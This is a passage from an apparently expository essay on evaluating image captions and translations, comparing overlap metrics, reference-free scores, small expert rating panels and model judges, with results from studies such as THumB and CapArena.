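English speakers had produced that entry by choosing among machine translations of the Arabic phrases and editing the result. The other six entries came from fully automatic systems of one type, most of them tuned to maximise BLEU. In one sentence, the edited entry used "will not attend" and "interfering" where a reference used "would boycott" and "meddling". The two judges gave this version 5 and 4 out of 5 for adequacy. The version from the system that ranked second by BLEU had a similar number of matches but left out the boycott, and the judges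 gave it 3 and 2. Across the six automatic systems, BLEU accounted for 87% of the variation in adequacy grades (R² = 0.87). With the edited entry included, that fell to 14%.

Callison-Burch and colleagues then compared a statistical French–English system with Systran, a system built on hand-written rules. They trained the statistical system on only 1/64 of the available data, so that its BLEU score was just above Systran's. Three judges graded 300 sentences from each system, and Systran was much better than its BLEU score implied.

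They objected to using BLEU to compare different types of system, but still recommended it for tracking changes to a single system and for comparing systems of the same type. Supporters of automatic scores defend a position close to this today.

The 2015 COCO captioning challenge provided a similar test with pictures. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016), who built Google's entry, report in *Show and Tell* where each score ranked the human captions among the 15 machine entries. The table lists those ranks beside the system-level correlations from Anderson and colleagues' test of SPICE, along with their figures for correctness and detail. "Overall" is how often judges found an entry's caption at least as good as a human one. The judges graded correctness and detail from 1 to 5.

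| Score | Rank of human captions | Overall | Correctness | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | 1 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| METEOR | 3 | 0.53 | 0.86 | −0.10 |
| CIDEr | 6 | 0.43 | 0.81 | −0.21 |
| ROUGE-L | 11 | 0.15 | 0.65 | −0.55 |
| BLEU-4 | 13 | 0.05 | 0.58 | −0.63 |

The SPICE rank comes from Anderson and colleagues, who used only the 1,000 pictures that the judges saw. On those pictures, the human captions ranked 7th by CIDEr and 4th by METEOR.

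The judges found the human captions at least as good as another person's caption 63.8% of the time, compared with 27.3% for Google's entry, the best machine on this question. Yet Google's entry had a BLEU-4 score of 0.309 with five references, and the human captions had 0.217. The wording of Google's captions was often highly typical. Vinyals and colleagues found that 80% of the top captions from an earlier version of their system appeared word for word in the training data.

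All five scores follow correctness fairly well, but most of them fail on detail. BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L tend to give lower scores to the entries that judges found more detailed. The jacket-and-sunset problem therefore also appears when whole systems are compared.

These correlations are calculated from 16 data points, and the human captions are an extreme one. Among the machines, CIDEr did better than its overall correlation suggests. It ranked Google's entry first, and its top five machines included three of the judges' top five. So the challenge gives strong evidence against using overlap scores to decide whether machines have caught up with people, but weaker evidence against using them to compare machines.

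### Five systems in a video task

TRECVID, a yearly benchmark for systems that search and analyse video, included a trial task in 2016 in which systems described clips of about six seconds. In *Evaluation of Automatic Video Captioning Using Direct Assessment*, Graham, Awad and Smeaton (2017) later paid online workers to watch the clips and rate the captions on a 100-point scale, using one set of captions from each of the five research groups that had entered.

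The systems' METEOR scores had a correlation of −0.602 with the human ratings. The correlation was −0.444 for a semantic similarity score and 0.800 for BLEU. At face value, the METEOR result implies that a developer who trusted that score would have tended to choose the worse system.

But the correlation of −0.602 is based on only five systems. By the usual approximation, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.97 to 0.60, so the true relationship could well be positive. The negative figure depends heavily on one system, from the University of Sheffield. The workers gave it 66 points on average, against 49 for the next best, but it ranked last on both METEOR and the similarity score. Graham and colleagues warn that their estimates are not very reliable, though they did find that BLEU's correlation was significantly higher than METEOR's, the reverse of the COCO result.

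The human ratings are less likely to be at fault. When Graham and colleagues repeated the whole evaluation with newly collected ratings, the systems' average ratings correlated at 0.995 between the two rounds.

Graham and colleagues measured how closely each set of captions, including one written by people, resembled all the others. The human captions resembled the others least, followed by Sheffield's, and the workers rated these two sets highest. The human captions were distinctive partly because their writers had instructions to say who was in the clip, what they were doing, where and when.

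### Training a system to maximise a score

The problems grow when a developer trains a model to raise a score and also uses that score to judge the result. A captioning model normally learns by predicting the next word of human captions. From about 2017, many researchers added a second stage of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model writes a caption for a training picture, and a program computes the caption's CIDEr score against the references. Training then makes the words of high-scoring captions more likely and those of low-scoring captions less likely.

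When a captioning model is trained to raise its CIDEr score, anything that raises the score becomes more common in its captions, whether or not a reader would want it. *Describing like humans* (2019) points out that words which don't help the score become rarer. In its experiments, giving CIDEr more weight made captions more accurate by the usual measures but less varied.

The training can also damage grammar. *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior* (2018) compared a model trained in this way with one restricted to word sequences common in human captions. The unrestricted model scored higher on the COCO test server, but 72.7% of its captions ended badly, for example by breaking off after "on a". Human raters preferred the restricted model. CIDEr probably encourages such endings because many references contain "on a", so adding those words often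 gains a match, while guessing the next noun risks a mismatch.

Other papers report similar problems. *Improving Image Captioning with Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) reports that models trained to raise one automatic score produce captions with logical errors and unnatural style, and that this training does not reliably raise other scores. In *Learning Compact Reward for Image Captioning* (2020), training on CIDEr improved automatic scores, but the captions were less grammatical and human raters scored them lower.

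Each of these papers promoted an alternative training method, so its authors had a reason to stress the faults of the standard one, and the models are now old. Still, these faults are what one would expect from the formula. Anderson and colleagues saw a similar risk in their own score, SPICE. Because it ignores grammar, a system could score well by producing the right objects, attributes and relations in ungrammatical text.

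One remedy is to change the reward used in training. *Reinforcing an Image Caption Generator Using Off-Line Human Feedback* (2019) used caption ratings from earlier human evaluations, and human raters judged the resulting captions better. This approach still requires people to rate captions.

### Scores without references can be exploited too

Reference-free scores avoid some of these problems because they do not penalise a correct paraphrase for differing from someone else's wording. But removing the reference also removes information that a system could not access in advance.

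Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, put the argument formally. A reference-free score M takes an input x and an output y and returns a number. A translation system does much the same when it searches for the output that it rates highest. So every reference-free score implies a translation system of its own:

best output = the y that maximises M(x, y)

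If a metric scores a translation using only the source text x and no reference, a system can search for the highest-scoring output while translating. By definition, no other system can get a higher score on that metric. A system cannot do this search with BLEU because it does not have the reference.

Deutsch and colleagues tested this on three scores. One was Prism-src, which rates a translation by the probability that a particular translation model assigns to it, so they used that model to translate. The German sentence "er hat nur einen mächtigen Kater" means that he only has quite a hangover, but "Kater" can also mean a tomcat. The model translated the sentence as "he has only one powerful cat", which got a Prism-src score of −0.4, well above the −1.6 for the correct human translation.

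COMET-QE is a version of the learned score COMET that works without references. It does not generate text, so Deutsch and colleagues had an existing system produce several translations of each sentence and kept the one with the highest COMET-QE score. From German to English, the selected translations averaged 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best entry at WMT in 2019. But the quality of the selected translations was often only average or worse on reference-based scores.

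Reference-free scores can also be biased against human translations. On the German–English data, Prism-src ranked them below all but one machine system. To explain this, Deutsch and colleagues compared each system's output with the translation that the metric scores highest. Systems whose output was closer to that translation scored higher, with average correlations of 0.95 for Prism-src and 0.92 for COMET-QE. A translation that is better than the top-scoring one still loses points for being different. COMET-QE was less biased against human translations, probably because its training data included human ratings of them.

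In their experiments, Deutsch and colleagues did not have people rate the optimised outputs, because a fair comparison would have meant rating all the other systems again. They relied instead on reference-based scores, which have their own faults. They tested translation and summarisation but not captions, although the argument applies to any score that compares only input and output. An earlier study of Prism-src, which they mention, found no evidence that the score's preference for similar outputs had distorted the ranking of systems. Deutsch and colleagues advise using reference-free scores to diagnose what a system does, and measuring progress in other ways.

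### The colour of the grass is giraffe

In *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023) studied which errors automatic caption scores miss. They used a language model to turn questions about photographs, together with their answers, into sentences. By changing only the answer, they could produce a correct and an incorrect caption with nearly the same words.

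In one experiment, Ahmadi and Agrawal replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one, with the name of an object in the picture, or with a random word. For a photograph of a giraffe on brown grass, the correct sentence was "The color of the grass is brown", and one altered version was "The color of the grass is giraffe". The table gives average scores over 23,841 sets of captions. They rescaled each score, so the figures are comparable only within a row. UMIC and PAC-S are two other reference-free scores.

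| Score | Correct answer | Plausible but wrong | Object in the picture | Random word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.501 | 0.474 | 0.526 | 0.458 |
| PAC-S | 0.576 | 0.527 | 0.601 | 0.522 |
| UMIC | 0.487 | 0.242 | 0.354 | 0.275 |

All three scores fall when the answer does not fit the picture. When the answer makes no sense but names something visible, CLIPScore and PAC-S give it a higher score than the correct caption. Only UMIC, which was trained to separate real captions from altered ones, gives the correct caption the highest score.

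A harder test used wrong answers from a model that was given the picture. Such errors tend to involve things that are in the picture, for example answering "red", the colour of a car, when the question was about someone's yellow trousers. Over 38,383 pairs, each of the three scores failed to rank the correct caption first about 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. People failed on 15.4% of the 2,000 pairs they saw, by majority vote among five.

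Listing more objects can also raise CLIPScore and PAC-S. "There is a person, a sports ball and a baseball bat" gets a higher score than "There is a person", which is reasonable. But on average, scrambled sentences naming three objects also scored higher than grammatical sentences naming two. Training a system to maximise CLIPScore would therefore do little to make it write grammatical sentences.

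The captions in this study are stilted, and some are faulty. Workers checked 2,000 of them, and a majority judged 255 to be incorrect renderings of the question and answer. These faults could explain some of the failures but hardly the gap between 46% and 15%. Newer scores trained partly on corrupted captions do better on errors of this kind, but still much worse than people.

### Two captions for the same picture

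The table shows Berger and colleagues' correlations for the Flickr 8K expert ratings beside those for THumB, another set of rated captions. It also shows accuracy on two tests that use a score to pick the better caption of a pair. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Score | Flickr8k-Expert (Kendall's τ-c) | THumB (Pearson's r) | Two machine captions | Machine caption and its correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
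| BLEU-4 | 0.308 | 0.104 | 57.3% | 49.8% |
| ROUGE | 0.323 | 0.187 | 60.3% | 53.1% |
| METEOR | 0.418 | 0.185 | 65.3% | 66.3% |
| CIDEr | 0.439 | 0.224 | 64.9% | 54.3% |
| SPICE | 0.449 | 0.210 | 49.5% | 67.6% |
| CLIPScore | 0.514 | 0.319 | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Polos | 0.564 | 0.434 | 78.5% | 73.0% |

The two correlation columns use different coefficients, so the difference between them does not measure a loss of accuracy. The choice of coefficient probably does not explain the lower figures for THumB, because Pearson's r is usually higher than Kendall's τ on the same data. The captions are a more likely reason. People wrote all the captions in Flickr8k-Expert, but many belong to a different photograph, so a score can do well by rating those captions low. In THumB, models and people wrote the captions for the picture being judged, and the differences between them are smaller.

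The pairs show the same contrast. When people wrote both captions but one was for another picture, even BLEU-4 chose correctly 92.3% of the time. With two machine captions, it was correct 57.3% of the time. SPICE did no better than guessing on these machine pairs, although Anderson and colleagues measured its accuracy at 68.2% on the same collection. Much of the difference is probably because they counted ties as correct, and SPICE often produces ties since it compares only a few propositions per caption.

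The last column shows results for machine captions paired with versions that people had corrected. The corrected caption should score higher, but it did so only 49.8% of the time with BLEU-4 and 54.3% with CIDEr. A correction often changes just a word or two, and the new words may be no closer to the references than the old ones. CLIPScore did much better, at 80.8%, but was right for only 56.1% of pairs in which people wrote both captions and both described the right picture.

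## The case for a small expert panel

The most direct way to find out whether a caption fits a picture is to look at both. Supporters of expert panels accept that this is too slow for daily development work. They argue that a few trained readers with a clear rubric should check a sample of the outputs before anyone relies on a score for a larger claim, such as that machines now write better captions than people.

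Chance affects a panel's averages more than an automatic score's, but a person who can see the picture can confirm that the sun is setting without a reference caption. Even a modest sample is enough to reveal an error as large as BLEU's when it ranked a human-edited translation sixth out of seven.

### Running a panel

Suppose a developer has an old and a new captioning system, and the new one gets a higher CIDEr score. The developer asks three people to check whether its captions really are better.

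The developer starts by drawing, say, 100 photographs at random from the test set. Choosing photographs on which the score looks wrong would turn up striking examples, but it wouldn't show how common they are. Each photograph gets three captions, one from each of the two systems and one written by a person. The human captions show how much the systems could still improve. They also test the score, because if it ranks careful human captions below those from both systems, it is probably measuring something other than quality.

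The developer then removes the system names and shuffles the captions separately for each photograph, so the raters can't favour the system they expect to win.

The rubric needs a trial run, in which the raters grade perhaps 20 other photographs and compare results. One rater may have taken off a point for a missing colour while another ignored it. They settle each such case, write down the decision, and agree on what each grade means. A rater who joins later can learn the rules from a tutorial with worked answers. A few attention checks, which are items with an obvious answer, will catch anyone who clicks without reading.

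In the main round, each rater grades all 300 captions alone. Raters in *Framing Image Description as a Ranking Task* (Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier, 2013) took ten minutes on average to grade 50 captions on a scale of 1 to 4. At that pace, 300 captions would take an hour, though grading several qualities separately would take longer.

Afterwards the raters discuss the captions on which they differ widely and correct plain oversights, such as an object that one of them missed. In translation, *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) had expert raters review and edit existing error marks. This second look improved the marks, mostly because the reviewers found errors that the first pass had missed. The developer should still keep the original grades, because agreement between raters can only be measured on grades they gave independently.

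The last step is to average the grades for each caption over the raters, and then for each system over the photographs. Because every rater graded both systems on the same photographs, a rater who gives everything half a point less than the others lowers both averages equally, and the gap stays the same. If a strict rater saw mostly one system's captions, that system's average would fall more. Zouhar and Kocmi (2026), in *Pearmut*, point out this risk for schemes that assign items at random. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, avoided it by giving each translator all ten versions of the same documents, in a different random order for each translator.

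The developer should report each average with an interval. A common way to calculate the interval is bootstrapping, in which a program repeatedly resamples the 100 photographs with replacement and records how much the average varies.

### THumB

Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, ran a panel of this kind and called the resulting ratings THumB. They drew 500 random photographs from the COCO test data and took five captions for each, one written by a person and one from each of the captioning systems Up-Down, Unified-VLP, VinVL-base and VinVL-large.

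Four of the paper's authors did all the grading. They developed the rubric on the first 250 captions, for 50 photographs, and then graded the other 2,250. For each photograph, one rater graded the five captions in shuffled order, and a second rater checked the grades and changed them where necessary. Two of the four were native English speakers, and at least one of them judged the fluency of every caption.

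Each caption got two main grades from 1 to 5. Precision is how accurate the caption is, and recall is how much of the important content of the picture it covers. For recall, the raters often asked themselves what picture the caption would lead them to imagine. If it would fit many very different pictures, the recall grade should be low. The total is

total = (precision + recall) / 2 − penalties

The raters deduct points for problems with fluency, conciseness and wording about people. A caption loses 0.1 for a slip that software could easily fix, such as "a otter". It loses 0.5 for an error like "A good stands in the grass", where "good" should be "goose", or for needless repetition. A comment on someone's looks, such as "very pretty girl", also loses 0.5, and worse cases lose 2. The raters first planned to grade fluency from 1 to 5 as well, but found that nearly all the machine captions were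 fluent. The average fluency penalty was only 0.01.

One of the photographs shows a broken fire hydrant whose spray has made a rainbow. CIDEr scores are conventionally scaled up, so values above 100 are normal.

| Caption | Written by | Precision | Recall | Average | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A red fire hydrant spewing water on a street. | machine | 5 | 3 | 4 | 139.2 |
| A red fire hydrant spraying water on a street. | machine | 5 | 3 | 4 | 205.2 |
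| A busted red fire hydrant spewing water all over a street creating a rainbow. | person | 5 | 5 | 5 | 120.5 |

All three captions are accurate, so they all get 5 for precision. The machine captions leave out the rainbow and lose two points for recall. CIDEr gives the human caption the lowest score, probably because few of its rarer phrases occur in the references. Changing "spewing" to "spraying" raises the CIDEr score by 66 points, although both versions describe the picture equally well.

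With two main grades, a single mistake could easily lower both. In another photograph, an otter lies next to two frisbees, and Up-Down generated the caption "A dog playing with a frisbee on the ground". The raters gave it 3 for precision because both the animal and the number of frisbees are wrong. It would also have lost points for recall, since it mentions neither an otter nor a second frisbee, so Kasai and colleagues mentally corrected such mistakes before grading recall. They treated the caption as describing an otter playing with two frisbees and gave it 4 for recall.

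They justify this rule by comparing two imaginary captions for the same photograph. "There is something on something" is true but useless, so it gets 5 for precision and 1 for recall, an average of 3. "A dog on the beach with two pink and yellow frisbees" names the wrong animal, so it gets 3 for precision, but it gets 5 for recall, an average of 4. If the wrong animal also lowered its recall by two points, the two captions would tie. The rule doesn't apply to invented objects, because nothing in the picture corresponds to them.

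These are the averages over all 500 photographs:

| Captions by | Precision | Recall | Total | BLEU | CIDEr | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.82 | 4.35 | 4.56 | 26.2 | 111.5 | 0.791 |
| VinVL-large | 4.54 | 3.97 | 4.25 | 33.3 | 141.8 | 0.784 |
| VinVL-base | 4.47 | 3.95 | 4.21 | 32.3 | 138.4 | 0.779 |
| Unified-VLP | 4.35 | 3.77 | 4.06 | 31.6 | 128.5 | 0.771 |
| Up-Down | 4.29 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 28.4 | 110.7 | 0.746 |

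The panel scored the human captions 0.31 points higher than the best machine's, and the 90% intervals for the totals extend at most 0.05 points either side. The human captions lead on both precision and recall, so weighting either more heavily would not change the result. BLEU ranked the human captions last and CIDEr ranked them fourth. On the public COCO leaderboard, which ranks entries by CIDEr, human captions were in 250th place. CLIPScore ranked them first, but by only 0.007.

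However, BLEU, CIDEr and CLIPScore all rank the four machines in the same order as the panel. A developer who only wanted to rank these systems did not need the panel, as supporters of automatic scores would expect. The disagreement appeared only because Kasai and colleagues included human captions. Training may explain part of it, because the developers of both VinVL models and Unified-VLP had trained them to maximise CIDEr. The version of Up-Down in the test had no such training, but its CIDEr score is still almost the same as that of the human captions, although the panel graded its captions 0.68 points lower.

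The human average is somewhat inflated. Some COCO captions are careless, and Kasai and colleagues wanted to know how well a person does with reasonable effort. They therefore replaced the human caption for the 13% of photographs where its total would have been below 4.0, but they did not replace any machine captions. If the rejected captions would have averaged 3 and their replacements were typical, the human lead without replacement would have been about 0.11 instead of 0.31. The lead would have disappeared only if the rejected captions had averaged about 2.2 or less. The panel would therefore probably still have ranked the human captions first, but by much less.

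These models are also old, with the newest dating from 2021, and all four write a single short sentence. The result therefore doesn't show how people compare with current vision-language models, which can write long, detailed descriptions. It is still good evidence that the most popular scores could reverse a difference that careful readers agreed on.

### The wording of the grades

Flickr8k-Expert, the set of ratings from Hodosh and colleagues, is older and simpler. Its 21 raters were native speakers of American English, mostly graduate students, whom Hodosh and colleagues called "experts" to distinguish them from anonymous crowd workers. Three of them graded each caption independently, and its score is the average of their grades. The systems in this study only chose captions for photographs from a pool of 1,000 written by people, so the raters did not need to judge the English. The best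 system's picks averaged only 2.08 out of 4, compared with 1.22 for captions chosen at random.

The table paraphrases the grades of Flickr8k-Expert and three other scales. The first is from Composite, another set of rated captions, whose instructions Berger and colleagues reprint. The second is a longer scale that Narins, Scott and colleagues (2023) wrote for the VICR dataset in *Validated Image Caption Rating Dataset*. The third is the translation scale that Freitag and colleagues used.

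| Scale | Top grade | Grades in between | Bottom grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k-Expert, 1 to 4 | no errors | 3: one moderate error or a few minor ones; 2: one major error or many smaller ones | caption unrelated to the picture |
| Composite, 1 to 5 | relates perfectly to the picture | 4: relates closely; 3: some relevance; 2: weak relevance | no relevance |
| VICR, 1 to 5 | objects, scene and actions correct, with positions and an interpretation of the event | 4: no interpretation; 3: objects correct, but no positions or setting; 2: objects partly correct | objects wrong, misleading overall |
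| Translation, 0 to 6 | meaning and grammar both perfect | 4: most of the meaning, few grammar mistakes; 2: some of the meaning, with significant parts missing | nearly all the information lost |

The Flickr8k-Expert scale counts errors but not omissions, so raters who applied it literally would give all three fire-hydrant captions a 4. Close agreement with these ratings therefore shows that a score can detect wrong captions, but not that it can detect uninformative ones. Composite's labels for correctness add little to the numbers, and raters must decide for themselves where "some relevance" ends and close relevance begins.

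The translation scale describes only the even grades, and raters use 1, 3 and 5 for cases in between. *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025) used the same scale and explained that a translation graded 5 falls between having a minor error and being perfect, perhaps because of its tone or subtle wording. It is less clear how to grade a translation that keeps all of the meaning but has poor grammar, because each description covers both meaning and grammar.

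Narins and colleagues call the Flickr8k-Expert grades underspecified and ambiguous. They rewrote the scale and trained their raters. Each rater graded ten practice captions and saw the experts' grades with an explanation. Raters who scored below 10 out of 20 points had to pass a further test on 20 captions before joining. Agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.58, compared with 0.49 for Flickr8k-Expert.

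The better wording may not be the reason, because the raters were also playing a game that gave them points, and therefore more pay, for matching the average of earlier players. That rewards people for guessing what others will say. Narins and colleagues had not yet tested their scale against a simpler one under the same conditions. Their training results are more informative, because raters who scored higher in training matched the experts' grades more often afterwards. This means people can learn a detailed scale, but it is unclear how much the wording alone adds.

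### One grade, separate grades or marked errors

A panel can give each output one overall grade, grade several qualities separately, or mark each error. An overall grade is quick and often enough to rank systems, but it can hide the reason for the ranking. For a photograph of pasta and broccoli, one system wrote "A close up of a plate of broccoli" and three others wrote "A plate of pasta and broccoli on a table". Both captions got a THumB total of 4. The first leaves out the pasta (precision 5, recall 3), and the second invents a table (precision 4, recall 4). A blind reader might mind one fault more than the other, and a developer would fix them differently.

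Separate grades can also expose weaknesses in an automatic score. In *Vision Language Model-based Caption Evaluation Method Leveraging Visual Context Extraction*, Maeda, Kurita and colleagues (2024) compared several scores with the THumB grades. One was their own method, VisCE², in which a vision-language model lists what is in the picture and then grades the caption. The figures are Pearson correlations for the machine captions only.

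| Score | Precision | Recall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisCE² | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| RefCLIPScore | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

The two look equally good by their total grades. The separate grades show that VisCE² is much better at detecting inaccurate captions but barely detects missing content. A developer who used it to choose between the three fire-hydrant captions might never find out that a caption had left out the rainbow.

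Marking individual errors gives still more detail. Freitag and colleagues asked two separate groups of six professional translators to judge the same translations, with three people from each group judging every sentence. One group used the scale from 0 to 6, while the other used MQM, highlighting up to five errors per sentence and giving each a category and a severity. A minor error adds 1 penalty point, or only 0.1 if it is a punctuation error, a major error adds 5, and a sentence too garbled to analyse gets 25.

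The two groups produced almost the same rankings. For English to German, their rankings of ten sets of translations differed only in one adjacent pair. For Chinese to English, the only difference was a tie for fifth place on the overall grade. The groups agreed much less on single sentences, with a Kendall correlation of about 0.5.

The marks were more useful for explaining the ranking, as these figures for English to German show. Lower error points are better.

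| Translations by | Overall grade (0 to 6) | All error points | Accuracy errors | Fluency errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human translator | 5.16 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Tohoku | 3.95 | 2.02 | 1.40 | 0.61 |
| OPPO | 3.79 | 2.25 | 1.63 | 0.62 |
| eTranslation | 3.68 | 2.33 | 1.78 | 0.56 |

eTranslation got the lowest overall grades of these three machines. The error points show that it wrote the most fluent German of all the machines in the test, and that it scored lower overall because it more often got the meaning wrong. Its developers would therefore know to work on accuracy.

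Freitag and colleagues also argue that marking errors separates close systems better than overall grades do. They cite two Chinese-to-English systems, Tencent and DiDi, which are only 0.04 points apart on the overall grade but much further apart in error points. However, the two methods use different units, and by either method the gap is roughly a third of the distance between the best and worst machines, so this example doesn't support the argument.

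Raters who mark errors in a caption can highlight a wrong word, but they have nothing to highlight when the caption leaves out a detail, such as a rainbow. Kasai and colleagues' recall grade avoids this weakness. A panel that marks errors in captions would need to add a list of missing details or a separate grade for coverage.

### How often researchers check

Fewer than a third of the captioning papers in Berger and colleagues' survey (94 of 314) included a human evaluation. The most common method was a side-by-side choice between captions, closely followed by grades on a scale. Of those 94 papers, only 19 reported statistical significance and only 6 reported agreement between raters. So from most of the surveyed papers, the reader learns either nothing about human opinion or an average with no sign of how reliable it is.

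Zouhar and Kocmi looked at 82 papers about translation models from major language-processing conferences in 2025 and found that 55 had no human evaluation. They attribute this partly to a shortage of people who know the languages and partly to software that is hard to set up. Their tool, Pearmut, comes with tutorials, attention checks and significance tests. In a small trial, five researchers took an average of 11 minutes to get it running, compared with averages of 19 to 25 minutes for four other tools.

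Set-up takes only a small part of the total time, though. In a second trial, ten bilingual raters marked errors and graded translations with the same tool, taking about two minutes per translation. At that rate, one person would need about ten hours to judge 300 translations, compared with an hour for 300 simple caption grades.

### Objections to small panels

Kasai and colleagues wrote the rubric, graded the captions and then reported that the usual scores were unreliable. Researchers in that position may unintentionally favour the finding they expect. None of the four raters had built any of the captioning systems, and the shuffling hid which system had written each caption. But an experienced rater could often have guessed which caption was human, because several machines often wrote the same plain sentence for a photograph, while the human caption tended to be more specific and had more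 small English mistakes.

Better design can answer most of this objection. A research team can hire outside raters who don't know what it hopes to find, and settle the rubric before the main round. It can also publish all the grades so that others can check them, as Kasai and colleagues did.

Their evidence of agreement has a related problem, because the second rater saw the first rater's grades and decided whether to change them. They report very high kappas, 0.86 for precision and 0.82 for recall, but people tend to leave a reasonable-looking grade alone. A third rater then reviewed 100 captions and changed nothing. This makes gross mistakes less likely, but the third rater may also have left reasonable-looking grades alone. The three raters of each Flickr8k-Expert caption worked independently, so their agreement is better evidence, although they had a simpler task.

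Another objection is that three or four people can't represent readers in general. Differences in strictness are the easier part of this problem. Among Freitag and colleagues' six English-to-German translators, the strictest gave 23% more error points than the average, and the most lenient gave 15% fewer. One translator often marked wording as awkward, while another hardly ever did. Since each translator judged all ten versions of the same documents, these habits affected every system in much the same way.

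Critics also say, correctly, that the grades are subjective, however carefully the panel words them. Someone had to decide that precision and recall count equally, and that a major translation error counts as much as five minor ones. Automatic scores contain similar choices, such as METEOR's heavy weighting of recall. A panel that publishes separate grades lets readers apply different weights. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors, and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and clear differences among systems.

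A written rule for each grade would make the judgements more consistent. In THumB, Kasai and colleagues fell short of their own aims on this point. They wrote detailed rules for fluency and for awkward cases such as miscounted objects, but their raters mostly judged precision and recall from a general description of what to look for, without a definition of each grade.

What is important in a picture depends on who is looking, so no rubric can settle it. Kasai and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a table with a turkey on it. The human caption, "A table set for a traditional Thanksgiving dinner", got 5 for recall, while "A table with a turkey and other food on it" got 3. They acknowledge that this judgement is specific to North America. Raters who grew up elsewhere might have found nothing missing from the second caption, and adding more North American raters would not have revealed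 that.

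## The case for letting a model judge

A panel is too slow to repeat after every change to a system, so many researchers now use a model judge, a general language or vision-language model that they prompt to rate or compare outputs. Unlike a learned score, a model judge needs no training on human ratings. Researchers give it the picture or source text, the outputs and much the same rubric a panel would use. It returns a grade, a choice between two outputs or a list of errors.

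Supporters of model judges still want a human panel to judge a sample of the captions. The developer checks that the model's judgements match the panel's, and the model then judges the rest. Like a human rater, a model that receives the photograph can recognise a correct detail that no reference caption mentions.

### Six thousand choices between long captions

In *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) tested this view on the long captions that vision-language models now write. They collected 6,522 human choices, each between two captions of the same photograph. The captions came from people and from 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and openly available models such as Llama 3.2 90B and LLaVA-1.5. The human captions were the long, careful descriptions that accompany the photographs in DOCCI, a research dataset.

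The raters were graduate students in language processing, including four of the paper's authors. They saw the photograph and two anonymous captions, then picked the better one or called a tie. Each choice took 142 seconds on average, and the whole set took about 257 hours. The guidelines resemble the THumB rubric. They reward accuracy and coverage of what matters, with heavy penalties for invented objects and no credit for length alone. Cheng and colleagues had first tried grades from 1 to 5, but dropped them because the raters were too inconsistent.

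To turn the choices into a ranking, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each contestant a strength s and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_j − s_i))

Two equally strong contestants each win half the time, and a contestant whose strength is 1 higher wins about 73% of the time. A program finds the strengths that best fit the votes. GPT-4o scored at least as high as the human captions, while most of the open models scored much lower. GPT-4o's captions sometimes included details that the human writers had missed, such as posters in the windows of a building behind a yacht.

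Cheng and colleagues then used automatic scores and model judges to choose between the same captions. The table shows how often each method's choices matched the human rater's. It also gives the Spearman correlation, which is Pearson's r calculated on ranks, between the ranking built from those choices and the human ranking. VDC-Score turns the reference into questions and answers and uses a language model to check the caption against them.

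| Measure | Same choice as the rater | Rank correlation for systems |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 32.5% | −0.574 |
| CIDEr | 38.4% | −0.279 |
| VDC-Score | 55.7% | 0.890 |
| METEOR | 57.6% | 0.785 |
| Always the longer caption | 58.5% | 0.710 |
| Qwen2.5-VL as judge | 62.5% | 0.908 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 62.8% | 0.930 |
| Another human rater | 68.3% | – |

Ties count as a third possible answer, so random guessing would be right less than half the time. CIDEr and CLIPScore tended to give lower ranks to the systems that people preferred. CLIPScore uses only the start of a long caption, but this can't fully explain its rankings, because a version that handles longer texts still had a correlation of −0.226.

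The 14 models make 91 pairs. GPT-4o's ranking had a Kendall's τ of 0.802, which means it matched the order from the human votes on 82 of those pairs. METEOR's ranking matched on 72. The choice of judge made little difference, since three open models (LLaVA-OneVision, LLaVA-Critic and Qwen2.5-VL) all had rank correlations above 0.90. Giving GPT-4o a human caption as a reference raised its correlation to 0.943.

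### Right about captions, wrong about systems

METEOR matched only about five percentage points fewer individual choices than GPT-4o, but its ranking of the systems was much worse. VDC-Score matched fewer individual choices than METEOR but ranked the systems better. This is because a ranking depends on both the number of errors and which systems they favor.

Suppose people prefer system A's caption in 55 pairs out of 100 and system B's in 45. One judge reverses 30% of these choices at random. On average, A keeps 38.5 of its wins and gains 13.5 of B's, for a total of 52, so it still comes first. A second judge makes only 15 errors, but they all favour B, perhaps because B writes longer captions. A's wins drop to 40, and B comes first. The second judge gets the ranking wrong even though it agrees with people on 85% of the pairs, compared with about 70% for the first.

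Cheng and colleagues measured such one-sided errors by comparing each system's win rate according to a score with its win rate according to people. The two differed by an average of 4.4 percentage points for GPT-4o and 8.2 for METEOR. Always choosing the longer caption produced a particularly strong bias. That rule is often right about single pairs because better captions tend to contain more, but it consistently favours systems that write longer captions.

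These results led to an automatic test called CapArena-Auto. GPT-4o compares a new system's captions for 600 photographs with those of three baseline systems, using a human caption as a reference. The new system gets a point for each win and loses one for each defeat. The test costs about $4, and its ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.943.

GPT-4o is less reliable as a judge when the two systems are close in strength. It made the same choice as the human rater in 74.0% of the easiest pairings, such as GPT-4o against LLaVA-1.5, but in only 55.7% of the closest ones. A second person agreed with the first in 81.0% of the easiest pairings and 62.0% of the closest. A developer comparing two versions of one system would usually have a close pairing.

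### Newer judges and what they cost

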